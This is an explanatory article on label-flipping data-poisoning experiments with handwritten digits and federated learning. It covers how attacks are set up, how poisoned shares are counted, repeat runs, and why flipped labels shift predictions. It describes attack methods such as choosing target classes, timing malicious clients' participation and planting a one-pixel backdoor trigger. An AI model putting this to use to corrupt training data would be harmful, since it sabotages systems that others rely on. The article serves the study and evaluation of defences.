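# Label-flipping experiments on handwritten digits: what they measure and where they mislead about real systems

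## What a label-flipping experiment on handwritten digits is

A label-flipping experiment tests what happens to a machine-learning model when someone falsifies some of the labels in its training data. The experimenter takes a set of correctly labelled images, changes some labels from one class to another without altering the images, trains a model on the result, and counts how often the model makes the intended mistake on new images. The images usually show handwritten digits, and a typical flip relabels 7s as 1s or 1s as 7s. Researchers run these experiments to study data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data, and to compare defences against it.

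### The digits and the classifier

The digits come from MNIST, a dataset that its makers had put together by 1994 from two US government collections, one written by Census Bureau employees and the other by high-school students. It contains 70,000 grey-scale images of 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The ten classes are nearly balanced. The most common digit in the training set, 1, has 6,742 examples, and the rarest, 5, has 5,421. Very few of the original labels are wrong, which suits a poisoning experiment because the experimenter will have introduced practically every false label in the training data.

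A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. One of the simplest for MNIST is the softmax classifier, also known as multiclass logistic regression. It treats an image as a list of 784 brightness values, one per pixel. For each digit, it has 784 weights, and it multiplies each brightness by the matching weight and adds the products to get a score. To turn the ten scores into probabilities, it raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all ten. It predicts the digit with the highest probability.

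Training sets the weights through a procedure called stochastic gradient descent. The training program takes a small batch of images, computes the ten probabilities for each, and compares them with the labels to calculate a loss, a number that grows as the probability of the labelled digit shrinks. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and goes on to the next batch. The weights have usually settled after some thousands of steps. The program never checks whether a label is true. If an image of a 7 is labelled 1, the step raises that image's score for 1, just as it would for an image of a real 1.

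### Poisoning, flips and backdoors

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose collections supplied the digits, also publishes a standard vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. NIST (2025) defines poisoning broadly, as an adversarial attack during the training stage. For digit experiments, it is enough to define a poisoning attack more narrowly, as one that corrupts the training data, or the model updates derived from it, so that the trained model makes errors.

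The simplest way to do this is a label flip, in which the attacker changes a training example's label but not the example itself. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, contrast it with attacks that alter the input and keep the label, and with attacks that alter both. The source class is the examples' true class and the target class is the false one, so if the attacker relabels 7s as 1s, 7 is the source and 1 is the target. In the phrase "single targeted flip", "single" refers to the pair of classes, so an attacker who makes a single flip from 7 to 1 may relabel one image of a 7 or all six thousand of them.

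A targeted attack aims to cause one particular error, and an untargeted attack aims to lower accuracy in general. Label flips can serve either purpose. Giving random images random wrong labels will lower a model's overall accuracy, though NIST notes that this may require poisoning a large percentage of the samples. Sources define "targeted" differently. NIST reserves the word for attacks that change the prediction on a small number of chosen samples. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) applies it to an entire class. In its example, the attacker wants every 1 to be classified as a 7 and all other digits to be classified as before, since other errors might alert the model's users. Digit experiments generally use the word in this wider sense.

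A backdoor is a poisoning attack whose error appears only when the input carries a trigger that the attacker has chosen. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh built one on MNIST for *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, a later version of their work. They took images of assorted digits, turned one pixel white in the bottom-right corner of each, and labelled them all 7. If the attack works, the model reads an ordinary 1 correctly but reads a 1 with the white pixel as a 7. A label flip has no trigger, so its error applies to the source class as a whole, including images the attacker has not altered.

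### Federated learning

Most digit experiments now use federated learning. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* as a way to train on the photos and typed text in people's phones without gathering them in one place. In each round, a server sends the current shared model to a set of devices, called clients. Each client trains the model further on its own data and sends back only an update, the resulting change in the weights. The server then combines the updates into a new shared model using an aggregation rule. The original rule is a weighted average, in which a client with *n*<sub>k</sub> of the *n* training examples has the weight *n*<sub>k</sub>/*n*. Client data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every client's examples come from the same distribution, and non-IID when the distributions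 differ, as they do between one person's phone and another's. Federated learning suits an attacker because a client can relabel its own images and the server has no way to inspect them. Fung and colleagues point out that poisoning some of the updates has the same effect on the final model as poisoning part of an ordinary central training set.

### One experiment from start to finish

The 2018 paper introduces a defence named FoolsGold, but it opens with a small experiment without any defence. Fung and colleagues gave each of ten honest clients the training images of a different digit. The shared model was a softmax classifier, trained for 3,000 rounds. In each round, every client computed an update from 50 images chosen at random from its own data.

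They first trained the model with only the honest clients. Then they repeated the training with one malicious client, whose data consisted of 1s (the source class) labelled as 7s (the target class), and again with two such clients. They call these clients sybils, a term for several false identities controlled by one adversary. Finally, they ran each trained model on the MNIST test images and recorded its accuracy on the 1s, its accuracy on the other nine digits, and the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of 1s that the model labelled 7.

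| Malicious clients | Accuracy on 0 and 2–9 | Accuracy on 1s | ASR (1s labelled 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2% | 96.5% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 89.4% | 60.7% | 35.9% |
| 2 | 88.8% | 0.0% | 96.2% |

The MNIST test set has 1,135 images of the digit 1, so an ASR of 96.2% means that the model classified about 1,090 of them as 7s. It classified none of them as 1s. The row with no malicious clients gives the background rate, which is the share of 1s classified as 7s without any attack. That rate is zero here, so the attack caused the full 96.2%.

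The attack moved 1s from the correct class to the target class and hardly anywhere else. By subtraction, the share of 1s given a wrong label other than 7 was 3.5% for the honest model, 3.4% with one attacker and 3.8% with two. Accuracy on the other nine digits fell by only 1.4 points between the first row and the last.

These numbers depend a lot on how the digits were shared out. Two of the twelve clients were malicious, but only one honest client had any 1s, so in each round the server averaged in the effect of 50 correctly labeled images of 1s and 100 mislabeled ones. Fung and colleagues explain the result by noting that the attackers had twice the honest client's influence on the digit 1. When they later varied the number of attackers over a longer series of runs, the ASR rose sharply once the attackers outnumbered the honest clients who held the source class, which takes only two attackers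 when there is one such client.

The paper describes this setup as a re-creation of the baseline in the original federated learning work, but it divides the data more harshly than the original did. McMahan and colleagues sorted MNIST by digit, cut it into 200 pieces of 300 images, and gave two pieces to each of 100 clients. Most clients then had two digits, and about twenty had some 1s. Their paper calls even this division "pathological", because it was meant to test whether training would break. If two attackers had added 600 mislabelled 1s each to the more than 6,700 correct ones, they would have supplied about 15% of all the 1s in training, compared with two-thirds in the 2018 experiment.

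The model was also weak for this dataset. Before the attack, it got about nine in ten of the other digits right, while a convolutional network (a type of neural network that suits images) reached 99.44% in the experiments of McMahan and colleagues. The jump from 0% to 96.2% clearly shows that a small number of clients can take over one class, but it is a poor guide to how many clients that would take with a different model or division of the data.

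### How the digits became the usual test

Early poisoning research dealt largely with spam filters and intrusion detectors, not images. NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) had the same applications in mind when they studied false labels as a form of attack in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes by the boundary with the widest margin on either side. The paper shows that an adversary who controls some of the training data can subvert such a classifier, and it proposes a mathematical correction to make the classifier more robust.

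Biggio, Nelson and Laskov brought handwritten digits into these experiments in 2012, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. They used pairs of MNIST digits (7 against 1, 9 against 8, and 4 against 0), with training sets of just 100 images. The attack began with a label flip, in which they copied an image from one class and gave it the other class's label. They then altered the copy's pixels step by step, each time in the direction that most increased the classifier's error. In the runs they chose to illustrate, a single altered image raised the error rate from between 2 and 5% to between 15 and 20%. Their pictures show the lower part of the 7 gradually straightening until it resembles a 1. The flip by itself did much less harm, and they used it as the baseline for the full attack.

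For some years, label flipping remained a baseline for other attacks. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) extended the experiments from pairs of digits to all ten, and compared its attacks with random label flips. One attack used up to 40 optimised training points to try to make a classifier read 8s as 3s. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of ten years of research on attacks against machine learning, also used random flips for comparison. It illustrated poisoning with a softmax classifier for the digits 0, 4 and 9 and only 200 clean training images.

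Federated learning turned label flipping from a crude attack that more sophisticated ones were expected to beat into one worth defending against. A malicious client controlled its whole dataset and could join under several names, so an attacker could rely on the quantity of poisoned data instead of having to slip a few optimised images into someone else's dataset. Fung and colleagues chose MNIST as their baseline dataset because McMahan and colleagues had used it heavily to show that federated learning worked.

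The test has stayed popular for practical reasons, probably mainly because it takes little computation. A softmax classifier for MNIST has only 7,840 weights, and even the neural networks that people train on the digits are small. McMahan and colleagues chose datasets of modest size so that they could explore their method's settings thoroughly, and they trained more than 2,000 models in doing so. Small experiments are also easy to repeat. In their main evaluation, Fung and colleagues averaged five runs for each reported result. For one extreme case they simulated 990 malicious clients against ten honest ones, which would take far more computation with a large model.

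The digits are also familiar. People in the field know roughly what an unpoisoned model should score on MNIST, and even a newcomer can see the mistake when a model classifies a 7 as a 1. In 2012, Biggio and colleagues said they used the digits partly because the pictures give an attack a visible meaning, which a poisoned row of network-traffic statistics lacks.

Flipping a label is also easy, because the attacker only has to write down the wrong digit. The 2012 method, by contrast, assumes an attacker who knows the learning algorithm and the training data, which Biggio and colleagues call "generally, an unrealistic assumption", and who can work out how the trained classifier would respond to each small change in an image. NIST lists label flipping as a simple black-box strategy, meaning that it works without any knowledge of the model. Almost anyone who can supply training data could carry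 it out, so it is a reasonable minimum for a defence to withstand.

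## Setting up the attack: which digits, whose data and how many labels

Before flipping any labels, an experimenter has to choose a source and a target class, a training method, the number of malicious clients, which digits those clients hold, and which rounds they join. Papers often reduce most of these choices to a phrase like "10% poisoned". Two MNIST experiments that both fit that phrase can differ almost tenfold in how many labels they flip.

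### The pair of digits

Ten digits allow 90 different single flips, counting 7 to 1 and 1 to 7 separately. Most experimenters test only a few, and they often pick classes that look alike, on the idea that a model which already mistakes some 3s for 8s should be easy to make mistake the rest. In *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs* (2026), the attackers relabel 3s as 8s on MNIST, and cats as dogs on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. The models there generate images instead of classifying them, but the attacker faces the same choice. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) describes two systematic ways to choose the target. An attacker can average each class's features (the numbers a model uses to represent an image) and pick the class whose average is closest to that of the source class. Or the attacker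 can try each false label and pick the one that requires the smallest change to the model.

In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) tested whether the most easily confused pair is the most vulnerable. They used CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images in MNIST's format. They divided each training set evenly and at random among 50 clients, five of whom took part in each of 200 rounds. Malicious clients relabelled every source-class image they had. To choose the pairs, Tolpegin and colleagues first trained a model without an attack and counted its mistakes. On CIFAR-10, the model misclassified 200 of the 1,000 test images of dogs as cats, 56 images of automobiles as trucks, and only 16 images of airplanes as birds.

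They then ran each of the three flips ten times at each attack size, from 2% to 50% of the clients malicious, and measured source-class recall, the share of source-class test images that the model still labels correctly. The dog-to-cat flip did the most damage at only two attack sizes, and the airplane-to-bird flip did the most at four. With 10% of the clients malicious, recall fell by 10.2 points for airplanes and 7.9 for dogs. On Fashion-MNIST, coat to shirt was the most successful flip overall, although the clean model mistook shirts for T-shirts more than twice as often as coats for shirts.

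This result is weaker than it looks for the largest attacks. Once 40% of the clients were malicious, recall for dogs had fallen to zero, while recall for airplanes had started higher and could fall further. In another of the paper's comparisons, the three CIFAR-10 flips had nearly the same effect, a loss of between 6.1 and 6.3 points. The order also changed with the size of the attack. Relabelling trousers as dresses lowered recall by 2.4 points with 20% of the clients malicious and by 40.3 points with 30%, when it did more damage than either of the other clothing flips. A clean model's confusions therefore seem to be a poor guide to vulnerability, but the experiments don't establish that dissimilar pairs are easier to attack.

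The differences between pairs can be large. Sun, Sugrim and colleagues (2024), in *Partner in Crime*, ran plain label flips for every possible pair on three image datasets. With 30% of the clients malicious on Fashion-MNIST, they report an ASR of 32.4% for one pair and 4.9% for another. They selected these two pairs by how much a separate technique strengthened the attack, so the full range may be wider. *MetaPoison* (2020) covers all the class pairs of CIFAR-10 for a different kind of poisoning, in which the attacker alters images but leaves their labels correct. The attack could succeed with every pair, but trucks were the hardest to get misclassified and frogs the easiest. An ASR for flipping 7 to 1 is therefore mainly evidence about that pair. Small models train quickly on MNIST, so an experimenter who wants to draw conclusions about label flips in general can run all 90 pairs.

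Results also vary between datasets. Tolpegin and colleagues found that when 30% of clients were malicious, recall fell to 19.7% for dogs on CIFAR-10 but only to 58.2% for coats on Fashion-MNIST. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, call MNIST "intrinsically robust" and report that around 30% of the 50 defence papers they surveyed tested only on MNIST.

Some experiments described as label flipping change the labels of all ten digits, not just one pair. In *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening* (Shrestha and Joshi, 2026), malicious clients add one to every label, with 9 becoming 0. In *AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025), they swap 0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on. These attacks can greatly reduce a model's overall accuracy. In *AntiFLipper*, it fell to about 50% on MNIST when 40% of clients were malicious and the server had no defence. A completely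 successful flip from 7 to 1 would lower overall accuracy by only about ten points, because only about a tenth of the test images are 7s.

### Central or federated training

Central training uses one dataset, so the experimenter can describe the size of an attack by the number of labels changed. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports tests on MNIST with 5% to 20% of the labels flipped. Logistic regression lost 2.4 points of accuracy at 5% and about 7 points at 20%. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, lost about half a point at 5% and stayed comparatively stable as the share rose. The effect of a given share of false labels therefore depends on the classifier.

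Describing an attack on federated training takes at least two numbers, the share of clients that are malicious and the share of its own data that each one poisons. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) reports them separately in tests on spam and malware detectors. Poisoning 40% of the clients had only a minor effect when a quarter of each poisoned client's samples were corrupted, which is 10% of all samples if clients hold equal amounts of data. The paper treats 40% of clients as impractically high and 5% or less as practical, and at 5% the effect was negligible.

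Rahman and colleagues varied the share of labels that each malicious client flipped on CIFAR-10, with eight of 20 clients malicious throughout. Without a defence, the ASR was 32.8% when the malicious clients flipped all their labels, 5.0% when they flipped half and 3.7% when they flipped a quarter. All three attacks could be described as "40% malicious clients". In the partial flips, each malicious client chose a new random subset of images every round, so a given image would have its true label in some rounds and a false one in others. Flipping the same half every round would be a different attack, and readers can't tell which one a paper tested if it gives only the percentage of labels flipped.

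### Four meanings of "10% poisoned"

Suppose an experimenter divides the MNIST training set among 100 clients at random, so that the data are IID and each client has 600 images. The training set contains 6,265 images of 7s, or about 63 per client. If ten malicious clients relabel all their 7s as 1s, they flip about 627 labels. These clients are 10% of the total, and they also have 10% of the aggregation weight if the server weights clients by the amount of data they hold. They have flipped 10% of the 7s, but only about 1% of the labels in the training set.

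Another experimenter might take "10% poisoned" to mean 10% of the training set, or 6,000 images. An attacker who only relabels 7s as 1s would have to change 96% of the 7s to reach that number.

| What the 10% is a share of | 7s relabelled as 1s | Share of all 7s | Share of the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training images | 6,000 | 96% | 10% |
| All 7s | 627 | 10% | 1% |
| Clients, with IID data | about 627 | about 10% | about 1% |
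| Aggregation weight, with any division of the data | 0 to 6,000 | 0 to 96% | 0 to 10% |

The last row covers a wide range because aggregation weight depends on how many images a client has, not on which digits they show. Clients with 10% of the weight hold 6,000 images, which might all be 7s or include none. When the data are non-IID, the share of clients that are malicious is an equally poor guide to how much of a digit's data they hold. In the FoolsGold experiment, 17% of clients were malicious, and they supplied two-thirds of the 1s used in each round.

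Clients may also hold very different amounts of data. In the most uneven division that Rahman and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, clients had between 143 and 10,704 of the 50,000 training images. In a group of 20, a client with 10,704 images would have 21% of the aggregation weight under the original federated rule, compared with 5% if all clients had equal weight. With 40% of the clients malicious, the attack success rate was 18.7% when the server weighted clients equally and 21.4% when it weighted them by data size. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to the influence that large attackers gain. They ran each setting only three times, and accuracy varied a lot between runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

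A reader can calculate all four shares from the number of flipped labels, the size of the source class and the amount of data each client holds, so a paper that reports these figures does not need to define "10%" further.

### How the clients divide the data

To make non-IID data from a dataset like MNIST, researchers usually draw each client's mix of digits from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random shares that add up to one. The parameter α controls how uneven the shares are. Every client gets nearly the same mix when α is large, but a few clients hold most of the examples of each digit when α is 0.1. If the experimenter then picks the malicious clients at random, the amount of source-class data they hold varies by chance.

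Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, show how far this can separate the share of malicious clients from the strength of the attack. Their experiment, prepared for a summer school held in October 2026, uses sketches from an online drawing game. The sketches have the same 28 by 28 format as MNIST and fall into ten classes, including circles and donuts. They took an image model that other researchers had trained on photographs and trained it further on 40,000 correctly labelled sketches until it reached 97.5% accuracy. They then froze all but the last layer, which has 12,810 adjustable numbers, and trained that layer by federated learning for 50 rounds.

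Ten clients took part in every round. Each had between 1,015 and 1,890 sketches, in uneven mixtures drawn with α = 0.35. Malicious clients relabelled all their circles as donuts, and the server, which had no defence, averaged the results, weighted by data size. Perifanis and Pavlidis chose the malicious clients at random again for each attack size, so the three in one run were not necessarily among the five in the next. They measured the ASR on 500 test circles.

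| Malicious clients | Aggregation weight | Circles relabelled | Share of all circles | Share of all training sketches | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| 1 of 10 | 9.8% | 31 | 2.2% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 3 of 10 | 34.3% | 888 | 64.3% | 7.2% | 12.6% |
| 5 of 10 | 50.1% | 296 | 21.4% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 1,381 | 100% | 11.2% | 97.8% |

With half the clients malicious, the model classified three of the 500 test circles as donuts, the same number as without an attack. Those five attackers had half the aggregation weight but only 21.4% of the training circles. The smaller group of three attackers happened to hold 64.3% of the training circles and raised the ASR to 12.6%. The ASR was still rising slowly when training stopped, up from 11.8% at round 40. When all ten clients were malicious, the federated data contained no correctly labelled circles,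 and the model classified 97.8% of the test circles as donuts.

The ASR tracks the share of circles relabelled, not the share of clients or the aggregation weight. It also tracks the share of all training sketches, but only because that share is the same count divided by a larger total. The share of circles is easier to interpret. With 64.3% of the circles relabelled, false labels outnumbered true ones, which matters because of how training weighs conflicting labels. The same count is 7.2% of the training data, which sounds minor.

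Perifanis and Pavlidis ran each setting only once, with a fixed random seed, and tested only one of the 120 ways to choose three clients out of ten. They have no results between 21.4% and 64.3%, so the ASR might start to rise anywhere in that gap. Their model also had an unusual advantage over the attackers, because it had already been trained on clean data to recognize circles well and only its last layer could change. Of the 500 test circles, 403 were in that clean training data, which may have made them harder to flip. The ASR could start to rise at a different point for a digit classifier trained from scratch under attack.

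Both authors work for Indigma, which develops software for running federated learning, and they argue in the same paper that real deployments need protections beyond the training procedure. The table doesn't obviously support that argument, since most of the attacks in it failed. The authors have also published the code, which anyone can run in a browser.

### Which rounds the attackers join

All the clients in *Federated Art Chase* took part in every round. In many other experiments the server selects only some of them each time, which adds more chance to the results. Tolpegin and colleagues usually had five malicious clients among 50, with five clients per round. If the server draws them at random, 58% of rounds include no malicious client, 35% include one, and 7% include two or more. Their server gave the five updates equal weight, so the attackers' weight averaged 10% but was 0%, 20%,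 40% or more in a given round.

To study timing, they first let malicious clients take part only before round 75, by which point accuracy was improving more slowly. Source-class recall dropped during those rounds but recovered quickly once the attack stopped, although in a few CIFAR-10 runs recovery took an extra 50 to 100 rounds. The finished models were about as good as unpoisoned ones. They then let malicious clients in only from round 75 onwards. Recall swung sharply from round to round, falling when more malicious clients took part than in the round before and rising when fewer did. A change of three or four malicious clients between rounds could move recall by 40 to 60 points.

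The score at the end of training thus depended heavily on who took part in the last round. For coats relabelled as shirts, final recall averaged 89.6% when the last round had only honest clients and 51.5% when it had at least one malicious client. For airplanes relabelled as birds, the figures were 82.5% and 73.9%. Across the three pairs on each dataset, recall was about 12 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 24 points lower on Fashion-MNIST when the last round included a malicious client. With random selection at the default settings, the chance that it does is 42%, so an experimenter who trains one model and tests it once has close to even odds of getting the higher or the lower score.

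An attacker may be able to improve those odds by keeping its own phones available all the time. Tolpegin and colleagues point out that Google's phone keyboard used a phone for federated training only when it was plugged in and on Wi-Fi, which leaves many honest phones out during the day. They simulated such an attacker by giving each place in a round a 60% to 90% chance of going to a malicious client from round 75 on. When at least 10% of all clients were malicious, this could reduce source-class recall by more than 20 points. With fewer malicious clients it made little difference, because there were too few to fill the places.

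Early damage may not always fade. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), training sometimes failed to regain its accuracy after a severe attack. Those attackers used model poisoning, in which a client tampers with its update directly instead of training normally on false labels, and this can do much more harm in one round. Timing may also matter less when the server has a defence. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) tested a backdoor attack with several starting times against three defences that filter out unusual updates, and the ASR stayed between 9.6% and 9.8%. The defences largely stopped the attack whenever it began, which left little room for timing to affect the ASR. However, they wrongly flagged more honest clients when the attack started later.

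Many experimenters avoid having to choose when the attack begins by making the attackers active from the start. In *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* (2026), for instance, 20% of the clients are malicious from the first round. This is a reasonable default, but if the server samples clients, the final result can still depend on how many attackers it happens to pick in the last round.

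### How many times to repeat the experiment

Shrestha and Joshi's results on MNIST show how much accuracy under attack can vary between repeats. They trained for 100 rounds on moderately non-IID data with 50 clients, ten of them malicious, and ten clients took part in each round. Ordinary averaging reached a final accuracy of 98.6% without an attack, but under attack its mean over five runs was 72.8%, with a standard deviation of 32.8 points. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, at least one of the five runs must have ended near 40% or lower, while others finished well above the mean. A single run could therefore have made the attack look either mild or devastating.

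They also averaged accuracy over all of training, which gave 80.7% with a standard deviation of only 3.1 points. Much of the difference between the runs therefore probably came from chance variation in the last round. If the server draws ten clients at random, about one round in ten would include four or more malicious ones, and a run that ends on such a round will have much lower accuracy than it did shortly before.

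An average over the whole run also has a drawback, because it includes the early rounds, when even an unpoisoned model is still poor. Rahman and colleagues averaged only the last ten rounds, because they had seen single rounds fluctuate by several points when the data were very uneven. In their IID experiments on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, Sun and colleagues averaged the last ten of 25 rounds across three runs. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) recommends measuring an attack's stability and side effects as well as its success, instead of relying on one score at the end.

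Averaging over rounds can't correct for an unusual choice of malicious clients, since the same clients stay malicious for the whole run. Only new runs with newly chosen clients can. Tolpegin and colleagues ran most of their settings ten times for this reason. Sun and colleagues used up to 20 runs for non-IID data because the number of source-class images varied so much among malicious clients. Three runs may be enough when every client has nearly the same data and takes part in every round, but experiments with non-IID data need more runs and a record of the source-class share in each.

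An experimenter comparing two defences or two attacks should reuse the same random choices for both. Otherwise one defence might look better only because its attackers held fewer 7s. Shrestha and Joshi used the same division of the data, malicious clients, schedule of participants and order of training images for every method within a run.

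## How flipped labels change what the model predicts

A classifier trained on contradictory labels tends to predict the majority label. It should still classify 7s correctly unless most of the 7s in the training data are labeled 1, in which case it should classify them as 1s. This follows from the arithmetic of a single training step. Real experiments differ from this pattern in several ways, and the same arithmetic helps explain most of them.

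### The pull of one label

Write *z*<sub>i</sub> for the softmax classifier's score for digit *i*, and *p*<sub>i</sub> for the probability it gives that digit. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the labelled digit. The loss is 0.105 if the model gives that digit a probability of 0.9, and 2.303 if it gives 0.1. Writing *c* for the labelled digit and substituting the softmax formula gives

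*L* = −*z*<sub>c</sub> + log(*e*<sup>*z*<sub>0</sub></sup> + … + *e*<sup>*z*<sub>9</sub></sup>).

The training program needs to know how the loss changes with each score. The derivative of the logarithm with respect to *z*<sub>i</sub> is just *p*<sub>i</sub>. The term −*z*<sub>c</sub> adds −1 for the labelled digit and nothing for the others. The error signal at output *i* is therefore

*p*<sub>i</sub> − *y*<sub>i</sub>,

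where *y*<sub>i</sub> is 1 for the labelled digit and 0 for the other nine. A training step raises a score when its signal is negative and lowers it when the signal is positive.

Suppose that, for an image of a 7, the model gives 7 a probability of 0.9 and 1 a probability of 0.1. If the label is 7, the signals are −0.1 at output 7 and +0.1 at output 1. If the label is flipped to 1, they are +0.9 and −0.9. The flipped label pushes these two outputs in the opposite direction from the correct label, and nine times as hard, because the signal grows with the gap between the prediction and the label. The other eight outputs get the same signal under either label.

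If the model can't tell 100 images of 7s apart and 30 of them are labelled 1, then at the same probabilities the signals add up as follows.

| Images | Signal at output 7 | Signal at output 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 labelled 7 | 70 × (0.9 − 1) = −7 | 70 × 0.1 = +7 |
| 30 labelled 1 | 30 × 0.9 = +27 | 30 × (0.1 − 1) = −27 |
| All 100 | +20 | −20 |

Training will lower the score for 7 and raise the score for 1, although most of the labels are correct. The scores stop changing when the probabilities reach 0.7 and 0.3, because the correct labels then contribute −21 at output 7 and the flipped ones +21, which cancel. The average loss is then 0.61, compared with 1.39 for a model that is 99% sure of 7. That model does slightly better on the 70 correct labels but far worse on the 30 flipped ones.

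The same calculation works for any source-class share *q*, the fraction of source-class training examples that carry the flipped label. The average signal at the target output is *p*<sub>target</sub> − *q*, which is zero only when the model gives the target class probability *q*. The model predicts the class with the highest probability, so its prediction changes only when *q* exceeds one half. Below that point, an attack makes the model less confident but doesn't change its prediction. MNIST has 6,265 training images of 7s, so an attacker would have to relabel at least 3,133 of them, or 5.2% of the whole training set, to change the prediction.

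### Testing the majority rule

The FoolsGold experiment of Fung and colleagues covers three values of *q*. Only one honest client held any 1s, so *q* was zero without attackers, one half with one attacker and two thirds with two. The rule predicts an ASR of 0%, then a tie, then 100%. The measured values were 0%, 35.9% and 96.2%. In a tie, the model should give both digits about the same probability, so small differences between images would decide each prediction. The split of 60.7% to 35.9% with one attacker looks consistent with this.

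*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) tests the rule on MNIST with flip rates below and above one half. It flipped the labels of five digits at once, turning 2s into 7s, 3s into 8s, 5s into 6s, 6s into 5s and 7s into 1s, then trained a network with two hidden layers, repeating each setting five times. Accuracy was 97.9% with correct labels, 97.5% with 20% of each source digit flipped, and 53.0% with 60% flipped. The five source digits make up 49% of the test images. Under the rule, the model trained with 60% flipped would misread nearly all of them and nearly none of the rest, giving an accuracy of about 50%, within a few points of the actual result.

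### Random false labels

A single targeted flip gives every false label to the same class. Random noise spreads the false labels over the other nine classes, so the correct label can be the most common without being in the majority. If the false labels are spread evenly, the correct label stays the most common until 90% of the labels are wrong.

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues added up to 100 randomly labelled images to the MNIST training data for every correctly labelled one. A random label is right one time in ten, so at the highest ratio, about 11 of every 101 labels were correct and each of the nine wrong digits had about ten. Even with that small margin, a convolutional network reached 91% accuracy, while a perceptron, a model with a single layer of weights, reached only 40%.

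"Deep Learning Is Robust to Massive Label Noise" explains why a network can learn from mostly random labels. The random labels in a batch push its predictions towards all the digits about equally, so their effects roughly cancel, while the few extra correct labels push in the same direction and add up. Larger batches made the network more robust, which fits this explanation. The paper also tests skewed noise, with 20 false labels for each clean one and one wrong digit more common than the rest. Accuracy held up until that digit was almost as common as the correct one.

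These results are weak evidence of how a model would cope with an attacker, and Rolnick and colleagues stress that the noise they studied was not adversarial. They also added false labels without removing any correct ones, whereas flipping a label does both. In their experiments, losing correct labels did more harm than gaining false ones. The network needed about 2,000 clean labels to reach 90% accuracy with ten random labels per clean one, and 10,000 with fifty. They tried four learning rates at each noise level and kept the best, which requires correctly labelled images for measuring accuracy.

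### When a minority of flips is enough

The majority rule applies when the model can't tell the flipped examples from the correct ones. But no two handwritten 7s are quite the same, so a large network can learn its training images individually. It can then push the loss close to zero on every image, including the flipped ones, instead of settling at the probability *q*. This is called memorisation, and it removes the threshold at one half.

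Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 until they reproduced every training label. In one experiment, they relabelled between zero and 100% of one class as another. The network's error on new images rose roughly linearly with that share, rather than jumping at one half as an ideal classifier's would, so flipping 30% of a class led to about 30% errors. *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* (2019) makes the same claim about networks that fit noisy labels. For such a model, relabelling a tenth of the 7s as 1s should give an attack success rate (ASR) of about 10%. If the model instead predicted the most common label for 7s, the rate would be almost zero.

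Nakkiran and Bansal compare this with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new image the label of the most similar training image. If a random 30% of the 7s are labelled 1, the closest match to a new 7 has a 30% chance of being one of them. They prove the result for nearest-neighbour classifiers under mild conditions. They conjecture that it also holds for neural networks, and they have a lot of experimental support for this.

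Networks can also copy flipped labels on MNIST. In *Co-teaching*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) relabelled 45% of the images of each digit as one other digit and trained a nine-layer convolutional network for 200 passes through the data. Most labels for each digit were still correct, but accuracy fell to 56.5%, close to the 55% expected if the network reproduced the flips at the rate they occurred in training. The network copied the flips less completely when Han and colleagues instead spread 20% false labels over all the other digits. It scored 94.1%, compared with the 80% expected from perfect copying.

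The length of training makes a large difference to the result. In *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?* (2019), test accuracy on MNIST first climbs to a very high level, because the network fits the clean labels first, and then declines as it fits the false ones. An experimenter may therefore find that flipping a minority of labels has no effect if training stops early, but lowers accuracy if the same network trains for longer. Regularisation, a penalty that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, has a similar effect to stopping early. Nakkiran and Bansal show this on MNIST with a kernel classifier, which predicts from an image's similarity to the training images. The classifier reproduced the false labels on new images when there was no penalty, but its predictions moved towards the majority label as they strengthened the penalty.

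When the training set is small, a model can also predict the wrong label even though most of the labels are correct. Suppose 40% of the 7s are mislabeled and the model in effect averages the labels of the ten training images most similar to the one it is classifying. Wrong labels will outnumber correct ones in about one in six such groups. With 100 similar images, that happens less than 2% of the time.

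The effect also depends on which 7s the attacker relabels, because the model's prediction follows the majority label among images the model treats as similar. If a tenth of the 7s have a crossbar and the attacker flips only those, *q* is 10% for the digit but 100% for crossed 7s, and a sufficiently flexible model can learn to classify crossed 7s as 1s.

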